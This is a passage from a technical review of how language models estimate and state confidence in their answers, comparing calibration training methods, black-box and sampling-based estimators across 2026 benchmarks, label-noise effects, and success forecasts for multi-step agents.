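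| Same model, medical exam questions | 50.7%, 51.6% | 0.448, 0.115 | 0.508, 0.665 |
| Same model, CommonsenseQA | 68.6%, 71.6% | 0.282, 0.293 | 0.543, 0.639 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA (training task) | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics (training task) | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
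| Same model, five other datasets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |

On the training tasks, calibration improved greatly and accuracy hardly changed. The gains on new tasks were smaller, and on CommonsenseQA only the ranking improved. An average error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. On new datasets, the HotpotQA model also gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

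Training with the confidence reward reduced calibration error much more than prompting did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyze its own uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying reinforcement learning. On new tasks, ECE fell further, to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

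### Losses on hard problems

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues found that the combined reward can lower accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with it and compared the result with training for right answers only:

| Test | Right answers only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
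| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

The combined reward did better on the three easier tests and worse on the two hardest, so the averages are close, at 57.4% and 56.5%. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the first drop amounts to about two problems and the second to about one. But accuracy also fell on a hard programming test, from 32.0% to 26.7%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) likewise found that poorly designed confidence rewards reduced accuracy most on harder questions.

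One possible reason is that the reward gives a model little incentive to improve on problems where its stated confidence is low. The expected reward can also be written as $2pq - q^2$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $q$ is the stated confidence, so for a given stated confidence, each unit of added accuracy raises the expected reward by $2q$. That is 1.8 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and only 0.2 at 0.1, compared with 1 when the reward is for right answers alone. At a stated confidence of 0, the reward is 0 even if the answer is right. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards within each question, which would undo part of this effect.

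Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. In an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence, so the two goals push the parameters in opposite directions. They therefore reward answer tokens only for correctness and confidence tokens only for calibration. With this method, average accuracy was 60.8% and ECE 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward.

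One method trains a model to state a confidence close to a target, which combines whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) with the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same problem. The proof that this leads to honest statements assumes a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't one. Suppose the success rate is 0.7 and the two parts count equally, so the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns the most reward on average by always stating 0.85, even though only 70% of its answers are right.

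### Confidence that stays near the top

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that the models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of them. They prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model writes it, so a value that appears once in a thousand answers gets almost none.

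Training Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC. The model only shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Ma and colleagues used the same reward and model but got a different result, with average AUROC rising from 0.609 before training to 0.753 after. They had switched off the model's long reasoning, which may partly explain the difference.

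*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt that failed more completely. Over 437 training steps on trivia, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between about 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The attempt involved little tuning, so its failure shows only that calibration isn't easy to achieve. Fine-tuning the same model on written examples, with targets from a probe on its hidden states, gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031.

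Wang and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning on examples, but as a step before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model trains on low confidence as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones. They report that adding this step improved calibration and ranking with five reinforcement learning methods, at similar accuracy.

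### Targets from agreement and entropy

Agreement among a model's sampled answers could supply confidence targets for training without an answer key. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and fine-tuned each model to write its most common answer with a confidence level.

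Their main method still used correctness labels, because it replaced each level of agreement with the measured accuracy at that level. On a set of college-level questions, for example, agreement of 8 out of 10 might become a target of 0.35. They also trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement, which requires no labels. This gave an ECE of 0.23–0.40 on the training tasks, compared with 0.04–0.08 for the main method, but about the same AUROC, so the labels corrected the scale of the confidence without improving how it ranked answers.

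Neither version can teach a model to recognize errors that it repeats every time, because a wrong answer with full agreement gets the same target as a right one.

The improvement from training also looks larger than it would on ordinary questions. Training reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on GSM8K from 0.75 to 0.04, but the researchers had filtered the training and test sets to remove many questions with full agreement. This lowered the model's accuracy and made its original overconfidence look worse.

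Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, start from entropy instead. They turn sampled answers into vectors, build a matrix of the similarities between them, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ after scaling them to sum to 1:

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The entropy is 0 when the answers are identical and 0.69 when they split evenly between two unrelated answers. A curve fitted to answers marked right or wrong converts the entropy into a probability of error, so this method also needs labels. That probability is the target for reinforcement learning, which rewards Qwen2.5-7B for stating a probability close to it. The target is a score for the question, not for a particular answer.

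Training with entropy targets reduced ECE on trivia and search questions from 0.420 to 0.072, compared with 0.157 for training with a squared-error reward. The squared-error reward gave a slightly better AUROC, 0.834 against 0.815. On GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, ECE was 0.032 with entropy targets and 0.333 with the squared-error reward, but AUROC was 0.67 for both. The low ECE on GSM8K is surprising because the researchers fitted the curve to other kinds of question. It may be partly luck, since the result comes from one model and one new dataset.

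### Transfer to new subjects and new ways of asking

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia helped GPT-4.1-mini on other subjects. AUROC rose by 0.04–0.06 on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medicine and from 0.33 to 0.20 on law, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on misconceptions.

The training transferred less well between ways of asking for confidence. In a second task, instead of stating a number, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task didn't improve performance on the other, as it should have if both used the same internal estimate and training had improved that estimate. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model how to express confidence in one format.

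Training models on both stating their confidence as a number and making comparisons improved the stated numbers on new subjects more than training on the numbers alone. GPT-4.1-mini also got better at the comparisons, but Llama did worse at them than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

### Does the model act on its stated confidence?

A model could learn to state a confidence of 40% without changing which questions it chooses to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of about 0.91. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty rose to 100 points.

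Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. It shouldn't, because a larger penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right, though the paper counts this as a failure to consider costs. The models' mistake was in deciding when to abstain. When the researchers made that decision for them by applying the threshold to their stated confidence, GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties, adjusted for penalty size, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. Abstaining every time would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored even with this help, so their stated confidence was also too high.

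The study tested ordinary models and didn't compare them before and after confidence training, so it doesn't show that such training leaves their decisions unchanged. But the rewards described above give no credit for abstaining, so they don't directly encourage models to start abstaining.

Other experiments find a link between confidence and abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models abstained 3 to 22 percentage points more often on questions they had earlier got wrong. It also found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model chose to answer than to whether its answer was correct. A model can thus abstain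 more often when it is less confident and still fail to raise its confidence threshold for answering when errors are penalized more heavily.

A model can also be trained directly to decide whether to answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a reward of $1 - \tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. Four versions of this training, on 504 questions each, gave no consistent improvement.

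On TriviaQA, a separately trained scorer used to select which answers to show worked better than a filter based on the original model's calibrated P(True). It raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, it also beat the filter but still scored worse than never answering.

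## Which kind of estimator predicts correctness best?

Three benchmarks from 2026 each compared many estimators on the same questions, but their results differ on which is best. In one, the best methods combined stated confidence with repeated answers. In another, simple agreement among answers ranked first. In the third, the ranking depended on how many correct answers a question had. None tested a separate predictor trained on correctness labels, so they provide little evidence about learned estimators.

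### Methods that need only the model's text

Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and the multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They used 500 questions from each dataset for testing and another 50 for tuning. Methods that compare samples used five answers generated at temperature 1. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers against a reference.

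The table gives averages over the twelve combinations of model and open-ended dataset. A "stated distribution" means the model lists several possible answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase of certainty, asked once | 0.698 | 0.254 |
| Stated number, asked once | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated distribution, asked once | 0.771 | 0.141 |
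| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Average similarity of the samples | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| Stated number, five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| Stated distribution, five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 |

How a model is asked for its confidence matters about as much as which kind of estimator is used. A single response in which the model stated a distribution ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers. The older chat models that Tian and colleagues tested were also better calibrated when they had to give four guesses. Repeating the question five times raised the AUROC of every form of stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.09.

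SteerConf had the highest AUROC in five of the twelve combinations, but its calibration can be very poor. GPT-5-mini answered about 96% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.01 when it stated a single confidence score and 0.44 under SteerConf. This can happen because SteerConf's formula can only reduce the average stated confidence. Wang and Zhang suspect that GPT-5-mini takes the most cautious instruction too literally, which lowers the whole score.

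The methods did not all score the same answers. Those that only compare samples shared one set, and 69.6% of its answers were right. SteerConf picks its own answer from the five prompts, and 71.6% of its picks were right. This difference doesn't explain a lead of 0.04 or more over the agreement scores, but it makes smaller gaps hard to interpret.

Methods that check whether sampled answers entail or contradict each other mostly beat those that compare the answers' numerical representations. Two answers that give different dates can contradict each other and still have nearly the same representation. More elaborate procedures gained little. Having several copies of the model deliberate gave an AUROC of 0.787, about the same as the average similarity of five answers. Wang and Zhang think that copies with minority answers switched to the majority answer, even when it was wrong.

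On TruthfulQA the ranking changed. Two methods designed for multiple choice had the best AUROCs, 0.858 and 0.856. One of them, T3, has the model write an explanation for each option before comparing them. SteerConf fell to 0.765 and semantic entropy to 0.692. Semantic entropy's weak result is expected on a test of common misconceptions, because a model can repeat the same misconception in every sample.

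In an earlier test, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the text-only version of DiNCo ranked answers worse than plain agreement for two commercial models on SimpleQA. In the new benchmark, however, a simplified text-only DiNCo had an average AUROC of 0.80 on GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.75 for average similarity. Both results could be right, since the questions and models differ.

### Small open models

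In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods, including some that use token probabilities, on TriviaQA, the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming problems of HumanEval. They ran all 21 on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and a text-only subset on DeepSeek-V3. In their overall ranking for answers without reasoning, which averages seven metrics over the four small models, two graph measures came first: the average similarity of the samples and the estimated number of meanings. Sequence probability came next, followed by methods that ask the model to judge its own answer.

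The average hides large differences between models. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Sequence probability | Average similarity | P(True) | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.650 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.858 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.523 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.597 | 0.836 | 0.487 | 0.518 |

P(True) was the best of these four scores on Qwen3-4B but worse than chance on Llama-3.2-3B. It depends on the model's ability to assess answers, which the small Llama models apparently lack. For Qwen3-4B, P(True) is a good choice, and so is sequence probability, which takes no extra computation.

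The graph measures also didn't keep their lead on the large model, DeepSeek-V3. BSDetector, which combines agreement between answers with the model's own verdict on its answer, had a higher AUROC than average similarity on all three datasets: 0.582 versus 0.573 on TriviaQA, 0.810 versus 0.685 on GSM8K, and 0.448 versus 0.415 on HumanEval.

Reasoning changed the results more than the choice of method did. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, and average similarity had an AUROC of 0.457. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the model solved about 70%, and the AUROC rose to 0.884. Across models and tasks, reasoning improved the ranking metrics by 16% for methods that compare several answers and by 10% for methods that use one. On the programming problems, reasoning made the scores slightly worse.

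Some of the figures behind the overall ranking can't be right. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, the number-of-meanings measure has a Brier score of 0.070, so its ECE can be at most 0.26, but the paper reports 0.38. That Brier score is identical to the one for average similarity, so it is probably a copying mistake.

A bigger problem affects the methods that ask the model to judge its own answers. On GSM8K without reasoning, at most about 8% of Qwen3-4B's answers were right. Even a perfect ranking of such answers would give an average accuracy of only about 0.29 as the doubtful ones are rejected. The paper reports 0.38 for P(True), so that score must come from a different, more accurate set of answers. Several of the seven metrics rise with accuracy, so the overall ranking makes self-judgment look better than it is. The graph measures still ranked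 higher, and neither problem affects their AUROCs on TriviaQA.

### Why the winners differ

The two benchmarks' results agree more than their main conclusions do. In both, average similarity did slightly better than semantic entropy, by 0.02 in each if we use Ou and colleagues' results for small models on TriviaQA. It also beat a single stated number in both. Plain agreement between answers did best in Ou and colleagues' benchmark, but they didn't test SteerConf, DiNCo or a stated distribution, the methods that beat average similarity in the other benchmark. Their models were also too small to judge their own answers well.

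Both tests include Qwen3-4B, though in different versions. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of its single stated confidence was nearly the same in both, at 0.731 and 0.737. The AUROC of average similarity was 0.757 when the model answered directly and 0.837 when it reasoned first, which fits the finding that reasoning helps agreement-based estimators most.

Studies disagree about how well phrases of certainty predict correctness. Tao and colleagues (2025) found them better than stated numbers or token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while Wang and Zhang found them the weakest form of stated confidence. But in Wang and Zhang's results, phrases were clearly worse only than formats that make the model list alternatives. They trailed a single number by 0.024 on the open-ended questions and by 0.012 on TruthfulQA, where they did better than the number for Qwen3-4B.

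How the phrases were converted to numbers could account for a gap of that size. Wang and Zhang used a fixed table from earlier work, so "likely" always had the same value. A researcher can instead fit the values on marked answers or have another model read the phrase in context. These choices can change the order of the scores as well as their calibration, because answers whose phrases have the same value in the table are tied.

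### Questions with several answers or missing details

Most benchmark questions have one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* tests what happens when they don't, using three versions of each question so that the topic stays the same. The researchers started with 592 questions from MAQA, a dataset in which each question has a list of right answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one, and people checked and corrected the results, which left 539 sets of three:

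- **One right answer:** the question has enough detail to single out one item on the list.
- **Several right answers:** the question asks for any one item, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
- **Ambiguous:** the question lacks a detail it needs. One example asks which club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming them.

The comparison covers 16 methods on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1. The table gives PRR averaged over the five models, with up to 75% of answers rejected. The ambiguous questions are mixed with the clear ones because nearly every answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong, so those questions alone can't show how well a method ranks answers.

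| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average similarity | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA, with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
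| Stated number | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the greedy answer, was the best method for questions with one right answer, followed by stated confidence. For questions with several right answers, semantic entropy was best, and the performance of stated confidence dropped the most. All 16 methods did worse on average in every setting that went beyond a single right answer.

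*Why Don't You Know?* explains the fall by dilution: as with the primes below 20, a model that spreads its probability over several right answers looks uncertain. This surely happens, but the results for single models suggest that it isn't the whole story:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated number, one answer | Stated number, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
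| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Almost 90% of the average fall in semantic entropy comes from the two strongest models. For two of the other models, semantic entropy hardly fell or even rose. Dilution also doesn't obviously explain why stated confidence collapsed on the strong models, since a model can state high confidence that an answer is acceptable no matter how many other acceptable answers there are.

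Incomplete answer lists are another possible cause. The judge marked any answer that wasn't on the list wrong, even if it was valid. This should affect strong models most, because they make few real mistakes. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Naming any one item should be easier than finding one particular item, and the three smaller models did improve by 6 to 8 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 fell from 94.8% to 91.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 88.5% to 84.6%. If many of their "errors" were right answers, no estimator could have ranked those answers well. The check against human labels probably wouldn't have caught this, because the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge.

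In the mixed test, any specific answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong, and only a request for clarification counts as right. For GPT-4.1, 539 of the 567 answers labelled wrong are answers to ambiguous questions. The test therefore measures almost entirely whether a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, rather than whether it predicts that an answer is correct.

The uncertainty scores did not detect ambiguous questions well. A model usually answered one reading of the question with apparent confidence, so its samples agreed. Gemma's uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on the clear questions it got wrong. Stated confidence did best on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, with a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.53 on both, but on GPT-4.1 its PRR was only 0.31, below the 0.42 of sequence probability.

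The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of them never did. The prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer. A chat system without that instruction might ask more often, so these rates reflect the prompt more than the models' abilities.

*Why Don't You Know?* cites a related result by Tomov and colleagues, who found that estimators can fall to nearly chance level when questions are ambiguous, and who explain the failure theoretically. Benchmarks with a single right answer per question don't reveal this weakness. The earlier question "What is a date?" shows one way the failure can happen, since a model's answers can vary as much when they are all right as when they are all wrong.

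### Where learned estimators fit in

All three benchmarks leave out probes and other separate predictors of correctness. Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, which uses only text and would work with any service, but they test only methods that need no training. *Why Don't You Know?* excludes methods that use hidden states because many users have no access to them. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark, but "best overall" in such a test means best among methods not trained on correctness.

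The comparison by Kapoor and colleagues comes closest to covering all three families of estimator. The learned predictors did best at predicting correctness, but only they could use the model's hidden states and answers marked as correct or incorrect.

Giving the other estimators the same labels would narrow the gap in calibration, but not necessarily in ranking. A fairer comparison would allow each family of estimators the same number of labeled answers, to be used in any way. Researchers could use them to choose the sampling temperature and similarity measure for agreement-based estimators, and the prompt for stated confidence. The differences between prompts in Wang and Zhang's results suggest that this would help a good deal.

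Kapoor and colleagues also used models from 2023, and Ou and colleagues show how much agreement can improve when a model reasons before answering. It is unclear from this evidence whether a probe still beats five reasoned answers with stated distributions.

There is also a tradeoff between accuracy on one kind of question and accuracy across many kinds. SteerConf and the sampled stated distributions had average AUROCs above 0.75 on all four datasets without any training on the questions. Most of Cohen and colleagues' probes did well on the dataset they were trained on but were close to chance on others. Training a predictor is therefore probably worthwhile for a company that answers one kind of question and can grade a few thousand answers, but much less useful for a general assistant.

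### How far can the rankings be trusted?

Wrong labels lower every score. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the answers marked right are really wrong, and a fraction $\beta$ of those marked wrong are really right. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence score, the AUROC that a researcher measures is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUROC} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

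A judge that is nearly always right can still do damage when the model is nearly always right too. On the questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 had only 28 answers marked wrong out of 539, and the judge agreed with a human on 98% of a sample from several models. If 2% of GPT-4.1's labels were wrong at random, about ten of those 28 answers would really be right. A perfect confidence score would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.81. (GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached a PRR of 0.855 on these questions, which would hardly be possible with so many bad labels, so the judge probably did better than that here.)

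Random labeling errors pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5 in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same apart from noise. Errors that correlate with something a score also responds to are more harmful because they can change the ranking. Length is the best-documented case, as Santilli and colleagues showed in their test of word-overlap labels. Incomplete answer lists could have a similar effect. A valid but unusual answer is more likely to be missing from the list, and therefore marked wrong, and also more likely to differ from the other samples. An agreement score's low confidence in that answer would then be counted as a correct prediction.

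The 2026 benchmarks avoid some of this. Wang and Zhang gave their judge a reference answer, and HumanEval runs each program against tests. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the three versions of a question produced answers of similar length, so length can't explain the falls. But Ilia and Aziz found that most papers in the wider literature don't check their automatic labels against human judgement.

Small samples also limit the rankings. With 500 questions and an AUROC near 0.80, the standard error is about 0.02 if half of the answers are right. GPT-5-mini got only about 22 of the CoQA questions wrong, which raises the standard error to almost 0.04. SteerConf's average lead of 0.001 over the sampled stated distribution is therefore a tie. Both lead semantic entropy by 0.06, which is much too large to be chance because it is averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset. For any single combination,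 though, luck will partly determine which of the 24 methods ranks first.

Ou and colleagues' HumanEval results should be read with even more caution, because the test has 164 problems and the reported margins on AUROC are mostly between 0.04 and 0.05. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between P(True) at 0.703 and average similarity at 0.546 is probably meaningful, but most of the other differences on that task are not.

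Yes-or-no labels also conceal how good an estimator could possibly be. Imagine questions whose true chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an estimator that knows each chance exactly. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC would still be only

$$\int_0^1 2r \left( \int_0^r 2(1 - w)\, dw \right) dr = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Here $2r$ is the density of scores among right answers and $2(1-w)$ the density among wrong ones. The estimator's Brier score would be 1/6, about 0.17. Nobody could improve on either number without more information about the answers. So an AUROC of 0.82 might be close to the best possible on one dataset and far below it on another, and we can't tell which from the labels. Questions with known probabilities, such as draws from a described deck of cards, would let us compare an estimator's score with the best possible one, but they are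 very different from what most people ask.

### Access, labels and cost

For many users, access to the model determines which estimator they can use, regardless of accuracy. The table splits the consistency-based family in two because methods that use token probabilities have very different requirements from those that use repeated answers.

| Family | Access needed | Marked answers needed | Cost per answer | Typical failure |
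|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency-based, from token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | None for ranking, some for calibration | Almost nothing | Gives a high score to a confident error |
| Consistency-based, from agreement | Text only | None for ranking, some for calibration | Often 5 to 10 more answers, plus comparisons between them | Misses repeated errors and penalizes questions with several right answers |
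| Learned | Hidden states, or only the text of question and answer | About 1,000 or more, from similar questions | One pass of a small classifier or a second model | Loses accuracy on new kinds of question |
| Model-generated | Text only, or token probabilities for P(True) | None, unless someone fine-tunes the model | A few more tokens, or one more call | Stays near the top of the scale and changes with the wording |

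Published cost ratings can mislead when a service handles many questions. Ou and colleagues rate any method that requires training as expensive and a method that calls the model several times as medium. That is sensible for scoring a few hundred answers. For a service that handles millions, the training cost soon becomes negligible, while generating five extra answers multiplies the cost of every question.

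The best methods in Wang and Zhang's test belong to two rows of the table, so they need about five full responses, each with its reasoning and a stated confidence. Asking for the stated distribution just once keeps much of the benefit and makes the answer slightly longer, so it is a good default where a service returns only text.

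## Can correctness be predicted for long tasks with many steps?

The estimators compared so far mostly score one answer to one question. Dhamani and Maher pointed out in 2023 that research on uncertainty covered simple tasks and offered no clear path to complex ones. Their example, then hypothetical, was a software project that would take a model about two million tokens. Models now work as agents that call tools such as search engines, read the results and choose the next action, often for dozens of steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers and found hardly any on agents from before 2024 but rapid growth since.

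### Why scores for short answers don't carry over

For an agent, the correctness label applies to the whole run. A coding agent that fixes the bug has succeeded, even if it opened the wrong file along the way. Single steps often have no clear label, because their value depends on what happens later.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations. Repeating the whole task may be impossible if it involves sending an email or deleting a file, because the second run would start with the first run's changes in place. Disagreement between runs is also weaker evidence of error, since two agents can fix the same bug in different ways.

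Tool results can change the probability that an agent will succeed while it is still working. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of being correct, and the agent runs tests that every correct program passes and that catch 80% of incorrect ones. If the program passes, its chance of being correct rises to $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2)$, or 88%. A useful estimator therefore has to update its forecast as the task proceeds, by estimating $P(z = 1 \mid h_t)$, the probability of a correct result given everything that has happened up to step $t$.

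### Twenty steps at 95%

If a task has twenty independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. But an agent that notices and repairs four out of five errors leaves a lasting error in 1% of steps, which raises its chance of success to about 82%.

Errors can also depend on each other. With a 5% error rate at every step, all the errors could fall in the same 5% of runs, so that 95% of runs have none. Or every run could contain exactly one error, so that none is free of them. Step scores of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated in both cases. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues give

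$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two steps at 95% have a joint chance of 90% if they are independent and 93% if $\rho$ is 0.5.

Overconfidence at each step makes the forecast for the whole task too high. If an agent states 95% confidence in each of four independent steps that are each right 80% of the time, multiplying its confidences gives an 81% chance that all four are right, but the true chance is 41%. In Lin and colleagues' test on chains of four separate questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

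### Forecasts during a run

Lin and colleagues sort the research by source of uncertainty, by method, and by stage of the agent's work. The sources are ambiguous requests, missing knowledge, unreliable tools, errors carried over from earlier steps, and other agents. Five families of methods come from work on single answers: stated confidence, agreement among samples, token probabilities, conformal methods and ensembles. Three more are specific to agents: combining uncertainty across steps, using it to stop or ask for help, and training with it. The stages include planning, tool use, retrieval and memory. The most common combination of method and stage is sampling applied to retrieval, with 18 papers. No paper in the collection applies stated confidence to planning, although that would be easy to try.

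Their experiments are much narrower than this taxonomy. They test only stated confidence and simple scores built from it, so they don't show how sampling, probes or the other families compare. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. The researchers compared each forecast with the final outcome and computed a calibration error over all steps of all runs. They also included a baseline that used only the step number.

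The table gives calibration error first, then AUROC. HotpotQA runs had up to six steps, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, allowed up to 50.

| Score | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.293 |
| Same, recalibrated on marked runs | 0.028, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.549 | under 0.001, 0.498 |
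| Product of step confidences | 0.084, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.768 |

Recalibration corrected the average error but did not improve the ranking much. For Llama, it corrected the error by giving nearly every step the same forecast, about 11%.

The step number predicts failure well on ALFWorld partly because the test pools data from all steps. Successful runs finish early, so most late steps come from failing runs, and any score that falls over time gets a good AUROC. The product of step confidences benefits in the same way. But the step number wouldn't help someone decide at step 20 which of several runs to stop, since it is the same for all of them. Pooling may also explain why Llama's forecasts ranked below chance, since they rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to above 0.8 in the last ten. Computing AUROC separately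 at each step would show how much pooling affects these results.

The clearest result is that forecasts became overconfident late in a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen's average forecast was about 49% at the first step, when 66% of runs went on to succeed. At the sixth step it was still about 45%, but only 13% of the runs that got that far succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly, more than Qwen, but its forecasts were too high at every step and its calibration error was 0.248. Its forecasts ranked runs by their chance of success better than the step number did, but the step number carried almost no information because Gemini's runs were so short.

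ALFWorld has a built-in planner that can measure the distance to the goal after each action, so errors and repairs can also be tracked. Among runs with at least one step that moved away from the goal, the first such step came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. They later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in only 8–10%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps spent on repairs. That is plausible, but harder tasks produce more errors and failing runs last longer, so the figures don't show that the errors caused the failures.

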